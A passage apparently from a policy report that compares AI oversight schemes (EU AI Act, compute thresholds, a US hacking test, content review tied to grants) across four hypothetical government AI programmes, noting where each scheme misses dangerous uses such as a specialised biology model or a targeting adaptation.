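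Comparing new models with existing ones would spare most projects further safeguards. A small-budget model like GPT-NL would probably pass after a round of testing. Small teams would still need help with the cost of testing, so the funder should pay for the testers.

Public supercomputers give a government a second chance to set conditions. The operator knows how much computation each project uses, and can hold back the last part of an allocation until the team submits its test results. But the operator can't easily see what a team is training, and loses control once the team copies the model to other machines.

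Funding conditions bind only the people who take the money, which is a bigger problem in AI than in biology because private companies pay for nearly all of the most advanced models. Strict conditions could also push a university team to accept a company's computers instead of public funding.

### The four programmes under each scheme

None of these schemes handles all four hypothetical programmes well: a science ministry's open general model, a health agency's restricted model of viruses, a defence ministry's adaptation of a commercial model for targeting, and a defence agency's published research on making models harder to fool.

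| Scheme | Open general model | Restricted biology model | Classified adaptation | Published robustness research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Probably exempt as research | Exempt, though the commercial model is covered | Probably exempt as research |
| EU computing threshold | Below it at the size of Apertus | Probably below it | Commercial model above it | No large model to count |
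| US hacking test | Covered only if it is unusually good at hacking | Not covered | Commercial model may be covered | No new model to test |
| Review of content, with grant conditions | Needs a second review before release | Reviewed, if the rules include software | Reviewed, if reviewers have clearance | Approved quickly |

The AI Act covers the open model, which adds little danger, but probably exempts the biology model, which could add a lot. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because a small specialised model can also be dangerous. The revoked American order handled this better, because its threshold for models trained on biological data was a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

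Neither the computing threshold nor the hacking test catches the classified adaptation. They may apply to the commercial model, but a hospital uses the same model. The danger comes from connecting it to a list of targets, which takes little computation and no new hacking skill. A rule that covers this danger would have to depend on how the model is used, like the one Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose for AI that contributes to decisions about lethal force.

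A review of content can include that trigger, and it gives sensible results for the other three programmes, but it depends on the reviewers. HHS had a process and still couldn't be sure it was seeing the right projects. Reviewers of the classified programme need security clearance and independence from the people who want the system. GAO staff already audit classified programmes, but usually after the money has been spent, and a targeting system needs review before anyone uses it.
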